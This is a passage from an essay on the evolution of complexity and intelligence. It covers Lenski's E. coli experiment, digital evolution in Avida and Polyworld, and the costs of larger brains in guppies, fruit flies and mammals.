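Richard Lenski's bacteria are an exception, because his laboratory keeps their ancestors in a freezer. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. They live in a liquid that contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to do so, after about 31,000 generations.

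In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. At least one earlier mutation must therefore have made citrate use more likely to evolve, though it did not enable the bacteria to use citrate by itself. At the time it was reasonable to suspect a fitness valley or a series of neutral mutations, and Weissman and colleagues' 2009 paper listed citrate use among the traits that might need several individually useless mutations.

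Later experiments made this less likely. Erik Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux*, traced part of the preparation to a mutation that altered an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. That mutation helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism, so selection could have favoured it before the bacteria could use citrate.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Dacia Leon and colleagues (2018) added the mutation that first allows citrate use to bacteria from different points in the population's history. The mutation was already slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but it failed to spread at first because other mutations gave larger benefits by improving growth on glucose. Some of the mutations that did spread then made it harmful. Citrate use became likely to evolve only after further mutations had restored its benefit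 and the population had used up most of the easy improvements.

Each important step seems to have been useful when it spread, so this history does not require drift across a valley. It does give Alexander some support, because intense competition kept a promising change from spreading for thousands of generations. But the competition that eased was between rival mutations, while the bacteria remained numerous and had no surplus of glucose.

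Strict competition can also produce citrate use quickly if the bacteria compete for citrate. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained dozens of mutants, many within about 100 generations. Lenski's bacteria took longer to evolve this ability partly because other improvements gave them a greater advantage in his conditions.

### Finches that no longer had to sing correctly

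The Bengalese finch is the usual example of complexity that arose after selection weakened. It is a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, an Asian songbird. Japanese breeders have kept it for about 250 years, selecting for plumage and good parenting, not for song. Yet the biologist Kazuo Okanoya found that males sing their notes in a much more varied order than wild munias do.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon (2010), in *A role for relaxed selection in the evolution of the language capacity*, attributes this to relaxed selection. A wild male has to sing a song that females of his own species recognise. In captivity, breeders choose the pairs and no other species is present, so mutations that loosen the inherited pattern do little harm. As that pattern decays, what the bird hears and learns has more influence on its song, and more parts of its brain become involved. Deacon suggests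 that something similar happened to human ancestors, whose calls became less fixed and more open to learning.

An experiment by Miki Takahasi and Okanoya (2010) supports the first part of this. They had wild and domesticated birds raise each other's young. Wild chicks copied their own kind's songs much more accurately than the other kind's, whereas domesticated chicks copied both about equally well. The domesticated birds seem to have lost an inherited bias.

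It is less certain that relaxed selection produced the complexity. Okanoya also found that females respond more strongly to complex songs, so female preference may have continued to favour such songs after the birds no longer needed to be recognised. Domestication probably also began with few birds, which would have strengthened drift. A better test would be a wild population that no longer needed recognition but had not been caged or bred by people.

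Even if Deacon is right, a more varied song is not obviously more useful. Relaxed selection usually destroys functions, as when isopods that moved underground lost a working gene for sensing light. In the finches, the loss of one constraint may have exposed an ability to learn that the birds already had. It is harder to see how losing a constraint could create that ability in an animal that lacked it.

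### Can noisy selection act as if it looked ahead?

Alexander calls slack a group selection problem. A species whose members competed less intensely might eventually evolve eyes and do better, but any individual that competed less would lose out immediately. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay about natural selection and agency, proposes that noise can sometimes solve such problems. When selection is too imprecise to quickly remove a trait that is harmful at first, the trait may last until its long-term benefit appears. Evolution then appears to have planned ahead, which the essay calls "hyperopic" (far-sighted) evolution.

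Its model assumes a mutation that does an individual harm s now and spares its lineage a larger loss δw when the environment changes. The harm has to be too small for selection to act on and the benefit large enough, which gives the condition

1/δw ≤ Ne ≤ 1/s

With a harm of 0.1% and a later benefit of 2%, the effective population size would have to be between 50 and 1,000.

The condition identifies where a future benefit could matter, but it does not make useful mutations more likely to survive until that benefit arrives. In a population of 500, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% has about 58% of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation, whether it will later save the lineage or never be useful. The population would therefore keep a few mutations that later prove useful among a much larger number that are only harmful. The essay acknowledges that its derivation is very heuristic and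 that striking cases seem to be uncommon in biology.

Its main example is bet-hedging, in which organisms reproduce less on average to reduce their risk of dying out. A tribe can live in a garden, where it multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations and dies out in the other 1%, or on a heath, where it always grows by 10%. Average growth is higher in the garden, but every tribe that stays there eventually dies out.

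Noise matters little in this example because the short-term difference between the two types is enormous. If they shared a single population of a million, split evenly, the heath-dwellers would be gone after about six generations, probably long before the first disaster. They survive only because each tribe lives separately and makes its choice as a whole. Separation has the same protective effect in Wright's theory.

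Alexander describes a similar case with the opposite outcome. A solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a magnetic shield, but the shield requires 1% more energy. He concludes that the unshielded animals will drive the shielded ones almost to extinction between flares.

The two outcomes differ because of timing. Suppose the shield reduces offspring by 1% and half of a population of a million has it. After 100 generations, about 27% of the population still has it, so flares that come this often would preserve the shield by ordinary selection, without drift or slack. After about 1,400 generations without a flare, the original shielded lineages have probably died out. But if mutation produces a new shield once in a million births, about 100 shielded animals will be alive at any time, and they may allow the species to survive the next flare. As in stochastic tunnelling, a large population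 always contains some harmful variants, whether or not they will ever be useful.

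## What happens when evolution is run in a computer with selection on and off?

Lenski could replay his bacteria's history because he had frozen their ancestors. But nobody can switch off natural selection in a living population and leave everything else unchanged, which is the experiment needed to settle this dispute. Fossils record a single history in which selection, mutation and drift acted together, and any of them might have caused a trend. In a computer, a researcher can rerun a history with the same number of births and deaths but let chance decide which individuals breed. The researcher can also save every ancestor and undo a single mutation to see what depended on it.

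### Programs that copy themselves

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, the best-known system of this kind, in 1993. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (2023) describes it as the most widely used software in the field.

An organism in Avida is a short computer program. Its genome is a loop of instructions, each one of 26 possible kinds. Some of the instructions copy the loop into a new organism, one instruction at a time. Copying errors make some offspring different from their parent. Once the world is full, each new organism replaces an existing one, so programs that reproduce faster tend to take over. Nobody assigns a program its fitness in advance, so a researcher has to run it to see how fast it reproduces.

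A program can reproduce faster by doing logic. It receives random strings of ones and zeros, and it gets extra processing time if it correctly performs one of nine logical operations on them. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-digit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The program gets no reward if even one digit is wrong. The only logical operation among the 26 instructions is NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so a program has to build the other operations out of NANDs. EQU needs at least five, coordinated with instructions that move the strings around.

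The two easiest operations each double a program's speed, and EQU multiplies it by 32. These rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine operations runs about 34 million times faster than one of the same length that performs none.

### How the hardest task evolved

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic functions. After about 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, 23 of the populations had evolved the logic function EQU.

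The team traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful mutations did little damage, but the one immediately before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND as a rewarded task and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genome. The next mutation produced EQU and destroyed another operation, AND. Based on the rewards alone, the first of these two mutations halved the program's speed and the second raised it eightfold. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability.

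That program had 60 instructions, and deleting any one of 35 of them left it unable to perform EQU. The program also needed 22 of those 35 instructions for simpler operations, which had been useful before EQU evolved. A biologist who saw only the finished program, and not this history, might reasonably doubt that it had evolved gradually.

To test how much the simpler operations mattered, Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two of them at a time, in all 36 possible combinations. EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% when they rewarded every operation. No particular intermediate step was essential. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations went through more genomes, on average about 21 million compared with 12 million.

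A world that rewards only EQU is much like Alexander's planet, where an eye is useless until all its parts are in place. The result is consistent with his view that strict competition can prevent such a feature from evolving. However, the researchers got EQU to evolve by making the intermediate stages useful, without relaxing competition.

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had biased the experiment by rewarding the intermediate stages. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such stages to be useful. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks complex features can't evolve by selection, but it helps less in deciding how often useful stages occur in nature, because the researchers built them into this experiment.

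### Banning harmful mutations

In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those EQU depended on it. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested the importance of such mutations by having the software replace every harmful mutation with a neutral or helpful one.

In the long run, populations that still had harmful mutations became significantly fitter than those without them, although one might expect eliminating such mutations to speed up evolution. Some of the harmful mutations had carried populations across fitness valleys by stochastic tunnelling, in which a second mutation arises before selection has removed the first.

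Such events were very rare. On his blog, Covert reports that in 50 populations that each evolved for 45,000 generations, the team found 36 harmful mutations whose later benefits outweighed their harm. Only 11 of these, about one every 200,000 generations, were necessary for the population's further evolution.

According to the abstract published with the study's data, much higher or lower mutation rates reduced or removed the benefit. Populations without neutral mutations partly made up for their absence with pairs of mutations, one harmful and one that compensated for it. Simulations of RNA by Cowperthwaite and colleagues give some independent support. In them, a moderate increase in the mutation rate led to more harmful mutations becoming fixed and also to faster improvement.

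Sexual recombination did not remove the benefit either, which is surprising because sex can badly hinder valley crossing in large populations. But LaBar and Adami (2016) point out in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* that recombination in Avida is more like the exchange of DNA between bacteria than like sex in animals. The result may not hold for an animal whose two mutations are on different chromosomes.

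### Two routes to a larger genome

LaBar and Adami wanted to test Lynch's idea that small populations become complex because selection fails to remove slightly harmful DNA. They reduced the ancestor program to 15 instructions, with none to spare. They let populations of 10 to 10,000 programs evolve for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations of each size.

Complexity grew in both the smallest and the largest populations. The median genome grew to 35 instructions in populations of 10 and 36 in populations of 10,000, and was smallest in populations of about 50. Surviving populations of 10 could perform a median of four logical operations. The median was one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at every size tested between 10 and 1,000.

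The small populations grew their genomes largely through slightly harmful insertions. A longer genome takes longer to copy, but in a population of 10 the drift barrier is around 10%, so even an insertion that slowed copying fairly seriously could spread by luck. Large populations relied on rare insertions that helped immediately, which they found because they produced many more mutants. Populations of intermediate size had too little drift for harmful insertions to spread and too few mutants to find the rare helpful ones.

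Intermediate-sized populations are also calculated to take the longest to cross fitness valleys, but the reason here is different, because the large populations did not have to cross one. LaBar and Adami tested whether large populations needed lucky insertions by making every inserted instruction a blank, which did nothing until another mutation changed it. Large populations still became about as complex as small ones.

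Of the 100 populations of 10 programs, 47 died out after their growing genomes accumulated too many harmful mutations. Avida miscopied 1% of instructions, so a program with 15 instructions averaged 0.15 such errors per copy, and one with 35 averaged 0.35. When LaBar and Adami held the rate at 0.15 per copy regardless of genome length, no population died out, but the median number of operations was two instead of four. Some of the small populations' success therefore came from their higher mutation rate.

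The median of four also leaves out the extinct populations. If they count as having evolved nothing, the median for all 100 falls among the three or four least capable survivors. Drift produced some very capable programs, but populations that depended on it were almost as likely to go extinct as to survive.

The direction of mutation mattered too. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, small populations lost their advantage, and only the largest evolved a median above zero. This supports Lynch's argument that drift lets a genome grow or shrink depending on whether mutation tends to add or remove DNA. It also means a small population isn't enough by itself to make a genome grow.

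Some small populations may become less vulnerable to drift. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017) took the most common program from each of 100 populations of 100 and 100 populations of 10,000, then put its descendants in new populations of 50. Programs from the smaller populations had fewer slightly harmful mutations. The study found that this protection arose because small populations couldn't stay at fitness peaks where such mutations were common, not because selection favoured the protection itself.

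The biggest reason for caution about LaBar and Adami's result is that the rewards were so large. The easiest task doubled a program's speed, an advantage ten times the drift barrier in a population of 10, so selection could readily spread a new ability even there. With an advantage of only 1%, the ability would have had about an 11% chance of fixation by Kimura's formula, against 10% for a neutral mutation. In a small natural population, plenty of raw material may accumulate while selection still fails to spread the modest improvements that would make that material useful.

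### The same world with and without selection

Unlike Avida's programs, which do logic, the agents in Larry Yaeger's simulated world, Polyworld, have brains. They see, move, eat, fight and mate, and each is controlled by an artificial neural network. The genome specifies how many groups of neurons the network has, how they connect and how fast the connections change with experience. In these experiments, a network could have up to 217 neurons. It received a row of pixels showing the scene in front of the agent and controlled seven actions.

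*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes ten pairs of runs, each lasting about 400 generations. The first run of each pair worked normally. Agents had to find food and avoid being killed by others, and two agents produced offspring if they met and both tried to mate. There was no score to maximise. The software recorded every birth and death.

In the matched run, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the normal run, but the software chose at random which agent died, which two became parents and where their offspring was placed. The population was therefore the same size as in the normal run at every moment, and its genomes mutated and recombined at comparable rates. Agents still saw the world and acted in it, but nothing they did affected how long they lived or how many offspring they had. Any consistent difference between the runs should therefore come from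 selection.

To measure complexity, Yaeger used a simplified version of a formula from neuroscience, which he applied to the activity of each agent's neurons over its life:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the network, the average number of bits needed to describe the state of all its neurons. H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the number of bits still needed to describe neuron i once the state of all the others is known. Subtracting this second quantity from H(X) for every neuron removes activity that is unrelated to the rest of the network. A toy network of three neurons, each either on or off, shows the effect.

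| Behaviour of the three neurons | H(X) | Total of the leftovers | C(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switches at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three always match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two switch at random, and the third is on when exactly one of them is on | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Random activity scores zero, and neurons that all do the same thing score low. The score is highest when neurons behave differently but still depend on each other.

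In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008) report that complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it during about the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps. The original agents could not sustain their numbers, so their descendants had to improve or die out. During the same period, agents under selection spread between the two food patches roughly in proportion to the food in each, which agents in the runs without selection never did.

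Then complexity under selection levelled off. The runs without selection caught up at around step 7,000 and stayed ahead, averaging 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger's explanation is that the agents under selection had evolved a good enough solution. Once they stayed near food and mated often, most changes to their networks made them worse, so selection removed changes that raised complexity as well as those that lowered it. Without selection, networks kept drifting away from their very simple starting point, as in a passive trend. They stopped drifting at about step 10,000 only because their genomes were thoroughly random by then.

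Selection stopped favouring greater complexity at this plateau even though Yaeger had switched off the energy drain from neurons and connections, so a bigger network used no more energy than a small one.

In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity jumped again after step 20,000, apparently because agents had evolved a better way of behaving. Longer runs might have produced more of these jumps.

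Yaeger concludes that selection always drives complexity, though not always in the same direction. This stretches the word "driven", which McShea uses for an upward bias, and a level line doesn't show one. But the matched runs show why a record of rising complexity can be misleading. Someone who saw only the final averages would think selection opposed complexity, although selection had increased it when the agents most needed better behaviour.

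Yaeger's experiments also show that complexity is a poor measure of intelligence. In another experiment, he chose parents by their complexity scores and ignored how well they survived. Average complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs. Many of the agents spent their lives turning in tight circles, which kept their visual input changing, instead of looking for food.

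### Harder tasks and crowded worlds

If selection stops at a level that is good enough, harder conditions should raise that level and easier ones should lower it. Le Nagard and colleagues tested this with networks of 4 to 19 nodes that had to reproduce a target curve, a task that was harder when the curve had more bends. They measured complexity as the number of independent traits under selection, estimated from the effects of random mutations.

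Harder curves produced more complex networks. Larger networks matched the curves more closely, but networks of different sizes evolved similar complexity when given the same task. The team then gave a medium task to two sets of networks, one random and one already adapted to a hard task. Both reached the same intermediate complexity, some by gaining complexity and others by losing it. Mutation can damage each extra trait, so selection kept no more traits than the task required.

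In nature, organisms can make life harder for each other by competing. *Competition-driven evolution of organismal complexity* (Ispolatov, Alekseeva and Doebeli, 2019) models species that compete more strongly the more alike they are. Complexity in the model is the number of traits in which species can differ. A new trait, such as the ability to digest another food, lets the environment support more individuals but reduces the birth rate. In one example, the fully developed trait reduces the birth rate by 16%, and during part of its development the harm grows faster than the benefit.

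When a lone species splits in two, its descendants can escape competition with each other by diverging in the trait they already have, so a new trait doesn't evolve. Once four species have filled the available range of the existing trait, a newcomer has rivals on both sides. Their pressures along that trait cancel out, but they all push the newcomer towards the new trait, and this can carry it past the stage where the new trait does more harm than good. Alexander expected slack to carry species past this stage. Here competition does so, though the species still needs somewhere less crowded to go.

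The other species remain as simple as before. This weakens the argument that the survival of bacteria counts against a tendency towards greater complexity. Yaeger similarly points out that bacteria hardly compete with large animals and often live inside them. Selection could favour complexity in crowded lineages without eliminating simple ones elsewhere.

Ispolatov and colleagues present this as possible in principle. They chose the harm and the benefit, and made a new trait available whenever a species needed one. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* examines a related possibility in Avida, where organisms evolving in response to each other can keep changing what counts as good enough.

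### How much the designers decide

*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (2019) argues that studies with digital organisms are true experiments whose outcomes nobody arranges beforehand. This is true of the path a population takes and often of what it evolves. The successful populations in Lenski and colleagues' study took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU, and their solutions differed. In another Avida study, *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms*, programs evolved a way to count their steps. The researchers had not designed the task to require this and found it "a complete surprise".

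But the rewards strongly affected whether anything complex evolved at all. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none when they were not. The size of the reward also matters. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (2011) reported that programs evolved no new logical operations when the reward gave an advantage of about 7.5% or less.

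Avida's high mutation rate probably explains part of this. In that study a genome of 100 instructions had about 0.85 mutations per generation. If an operation depends on ten instructions, mutation will hit at least one of them in about 8% of offspring, which could cancel out a 7.5% advantage. Animals copy their DNA far more accurately, so selection can preserve much smaller improvements. The result therefore reflects Avida's settings more than any minimum advantage that complexity needs in nature.

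Polyworld's design affects the answer even though it has no list of rewarded tasks. Yaeger's agents lived in a simple world where food always grew in the same two places, so they could do well without solving many new problems. He expects richer worlds to produce more complex networks, but these experiments did not test that. They also did not test whether selection would still have favoured larger networks early on if every extra neuron had required more food.

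## What does intelligence cost, and when does it repay the cost?

Yaeger's agents needed no energy for their brains, but in real animals nervous tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other tissue. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reports that an adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. If a resting adult uses 1,500 kilocalories a day, the brain uses at least 300 of them. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third of the size. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* says the human brain uses up to three times as much energy as the chimpanzee's, which would put the chimpanzee's at around 100 kilocalories a day.

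The brain's share of the body's resting energy use is larger still in children, reaching over 60% at the age when connections between neurons form fastest, according to *From fossils to mind*. Judging by the paper's figures, brain size seems to be only a rough guide to energy use. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of a person's neurons but uses only about 10% of the brain's energy, while the cerebral cortex contains about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%.

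A brain also needs an uninterrupted supply of energy. An animal can't save food in a famine by running its brain more slowly, and Heldstab and colleagues note that the substances the body makes from fat can meet only 60–70% of the brain's energy needs. A single month of scarce food may therefore prevent a species from supporting a large brain, even if it finds plenty of food over the year as a whole.

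Growing a brain takes time as well as food. Large-brained mammals and birds develop slowly, start breeding late and have fewer young. Suppose that a larger brain delays an animal's first brood by three years. If 90% of animals survive each year, about 73% survive the delay, and each survivor needs about 37% more young to make up the loss. If only half survive each year, 12.5% survive the delay, and each needs eight times as many young. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that heavy predation that cleverness can't reduce may prevent large brains from evolving in many small species.

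Finally, learners make mistakes. A bumblebee needs practice before it can handle a new kind of flower properly, and young birds often fail to find food. This disadvantage arises only when an animal has something to learn, but the animal has to grow and feed its brain even if it never meets a problem worth solving.

### How much intelligence is worth having?

A simple model shows how these costs limit intelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an animal with intelligence I gets a benefit of 10√I at a cost of 2I, both in the same unit of reproductive success. The benefit has diminishing returns because an animal that already finds most of the food nearby gains little from getting better at it. The cost rises steadily because each extra bit of brain needs as much food as the last.

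| Intelligence (I) | Benefit | Net gain if each unit costs 2 | Net gain if each unit costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | −12 | 24 |

A small increase in I raises the benefit by 5/√I per unit of I and the cost by 2 per unit. These rates are equal when √I is 2.5, so the best level is 6.25. An animal at level 25 would be far more intelligent than one at the best level, but no better off than one with no intelligence.

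Halving the unit cost to 1 raises the best level to 25. In general, if the benefit is a√I and the unit cost is c, the best level is (a/2c)², so a modest fall in cost can raise intelligence a lot. But as long as each unit costs something, there is a level beyond which more intelligence does harm.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that smarter agents win out in the long run. In this model, whether they do depends on where they start. Selection favours a rise in intelligence from 1 to 4 but opposes one from 9 to 25 unless the cost falls. Selection is weak near the best level, because an animal at 4 or 9 does only 0.5 units worse than one at the peak, so drift may keep a small population some distance from it.

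The model may also explain why species that face similar problems have brains of different sizes. In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik suggest that if almost any primate would benefit from being cleverer, most variation in brain size may reflect how well each species can avoid the costs. For instance, lemurs that live in groups face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains.

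The model's weakest assumption is that the benefit depends only on the animal's own intelligence, which may not be true when rivals are also getting smarter. Researchers also can't use the model to tell where any real species lies on the curve. For that, they have to change an animal's brain or its ability to learn and see what else changes.

### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad, for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. They began with three stocks of 75 pairs. They had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they first let each pair produce at least two clutches. They then compared the weight of the parents' brains with the weight expected for fish of that length. The young of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line,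 and the young of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. They did this in each stock, which gave them three lines of each kind.

The lines diverged quickly. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, relative brain size differed by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males. By the fifth generation, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, the difference had reached 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%. The wild population must therefore have had plenty of heritable variation in brain size.

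Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained ones in a test of numerical learning. In a maze where males had to find a female, large-brained males learned the route faster (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014, *A larger brain confers a benefit*). *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when predators were present, but brain size made no difference to male survival. A possible reason is that males with larger brains also had stronger sexual traits (*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*), and a showy male may be easier for a predator to spot.

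The large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced fewer offspring. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that the fish did not make up for the smaller gut by eating more readily or digesting food better. Large-brained females also grew more slowly during their first ten weeks.

Healy and Rowe disputed whether the numerical test had shown better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The feeding study found no sign that the large-brained fish were keener on food, which might otherwise explain their results. The maze result also counts against that explanation, because the males were looking for a mate. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on serial reversal learning,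 in which an animal learns which choice brings a reward and has to relearn when the researchers swap the choices. Brain size did not predict how the fish approached the task. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some problems and not others.

Each comparison is between fish bred for large brains and fish bred for small ones, with no unselected line as a control. Large-brained fish may therefore learn faster because enlarging the brain improved learning, because shrinking it impaired learning, or both. In the model, moving from 1 to 4 brings a much bigger improvement than moving from 6.25 to 9, so the results may exaggerate what an ordinary wild guppy would gain from a larger brain.

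Still, the experiment found benefits and costs in the same animals, as we would expect if wild guppies' brains were already close to the best size for their surroundings. If a larger brain reduced each brood by 10%, a female would have to live long enough to produce 11% more broods to have as many offspring. A larger brain might extend her life that much in a river full of predators, but probably not in a safe one. Leslie Aiello, one of the two scientists who first proposed a trade-off between brain and gut, told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

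### Fruit flies that learn faster

Tadeusz Kawecki and his colleagues selected for learning itself and let the brain change however it might. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002), they gave each generation of flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. The flies then got fresh jellies without quinine. A fly that remembered which fruit had been bitter would lay on the other, and the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on that other fruit. They switched the bitter fruit from one generation to the next.

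The ancestral flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations all the selected populations did. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, explains that unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so the main change was that selected flies learned faster. They also remembered for longer, still showing a preference after three hours, whereas unselected flies had lost most of what they had learned after one.

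The selected flies also did better on a task they had never faced. The researchers blew one smell into a tube of flies while shaking it violently, then blew in another smell without shaking, and let the flies choose between the two. The selected flies were substantially better at avoiding the smell paired with shaking, and after repeated training they also remembered it better a day later. This makes the experiment more relevant to intelligence, because selection on one narrow task had improved learning about smells and dangers in general.

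Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from populations selected for learning ability competed less successfully than larvae from unselected ones. Larvae don't lay eggs, so they had gained nothing from the ability under selection, and their disadvantage came from having it rather than using it.

The flies selected for learning also died younger. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that this was the strongest side effect of the selection, which had not affected survival from egg to adult, speed of development or resistance to drying out. They also found that flies that had evolved long lives under other selection learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional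 stress* (2008), flies that had adapted to poor food as larvae also became worse learners.

The fly experiments are convincing evidence of a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Selection for learning shortened life, and selection for long life reduced learning. Drift could have produced such side effects in a single population, but they appeared in replicate populations.

Results in other species are less clear-cut. Male worms bred to be better at learning smells were less active and survived less well, but they fathered more offspring. *What are the costs of learning* looked for costs in parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, and found no difference from ordinary wasps in lifespan, fat, body size or number of eggs. The only hint of a cost was that the wasps' learning ability slowly declined once selection for it stopped, more than it did in wasps kept under weaker selection. The cost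 may be too small to see in any single measurement but large enough for selection to act on over generations. Selection can also fail to improve learning, as it did in one attempt to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell paired with shaking.

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the genetic variation to improve, or the costs of improvement may outweigh the benefits. The successful experiments are evidence against a lack of variation, at least for some tasks. The first reason also looks doubtful for fruit flies, because *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* found that they use learning to find food outside the usual laboratory tests. Cost is therefore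 the best remaining explanation, although nobody has added up the benefits and costs for flies in the wild.

### Did humans trade guts for brains?

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis in 1995. It holds that our ancestors met the energy needs of a larger brain by shrinking the gut, which also uses a lot of energy. The human gut is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. A richer diet, which is easier to digest, could have allowed it to shrink.

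If this is a general rule, species with relatively large brains should have relatively small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They compared the size of each organ with the body's weight without fat, because a fat animal would otherwise seem to have a small brain for its weight. They found no tendency for guts, or any other energy-hungry organ, to be smaller in species with larger brains, but those species did carry less fat.

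Fat uses very little energy, so this can't be a simple exchange of one tissue that uses a lot of energy for another. Heldstab and colleagues see brains and fat as alternative protections against hunger. A fat animal can live on its reserves, but it uses more energy to move and has more trouble escaping predators. A clever one may find something else to eat when its usual food runs out. An animal well protected in one of these ways has less need of the other. Humans are an exception in having both large brains and a lot of fat. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that we use relatively little energy to carry the extra weight because we walk on two legs.

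The original hypothesis has more support outside mammals. Guppies, frogs and toads show the predicted trade-off between brain and gut size, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports smaller guts in the larger-brained cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, which also invested more in each of their young. Birds and bats, like most mammals, show little or no sign of the trade-off. The guppy and mammal results may conflict less than they appear to. Laboratory guppies all lived on the same diet, so the energy for a larger brain had to come from elsewhere in the body. A lineage of mammals can instead find better food over millions of years.

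Humans seem to have increased their total energy use. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos after allowing for body size and activity. That is about twice the extra energy our larger brains need, by the rough figures above. The hypothesis was meant to explain how humans could power a larger brain while apparently using energy at about the same rate as chimpanzees. Our ancestors' guts may have shrunk as well, but this result removes much of the reason for thinking that they had to.

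Heldstab and colleagues favour the broader expensive brain hypothesis, in which a species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less for other things, or both. This fits nearly all the evidence, partly because it allows so many outcomes. Smaller guts, less fat or fewer young would all support it, and if a species showed none of these, one could say it must be taking in more energy.

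It makes the riskier prediction that brains should be smaller where animals regularly go hungry. A comparison of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators have smaller brains for their size than other mammals. Migratory birds, which need a lot of energy for their journeys, have smaller brains than birds that stay put, and those that migrate farthest have the smallest brains. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that two separate groups of rodents, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, had smaller brains at high altitude than their relatives lower down. These cases are fairly persuasive because the same pattern appears in such different animals.

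The costs of raising young seem to matter too. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, extended the comparison to all vertebrates and found that the largest brains for a given body size belong to lineages that keep their bodies warm and produce large young. Brains work more efficiently when warm, and a large newborn has had its parents' help through the period when its brain needs the greatest share of its energy. Among mammals, Heldstab and colleagues report, help from fathers is associated with larger brains, but help from other group members is not, perhaps because it is less reliable.

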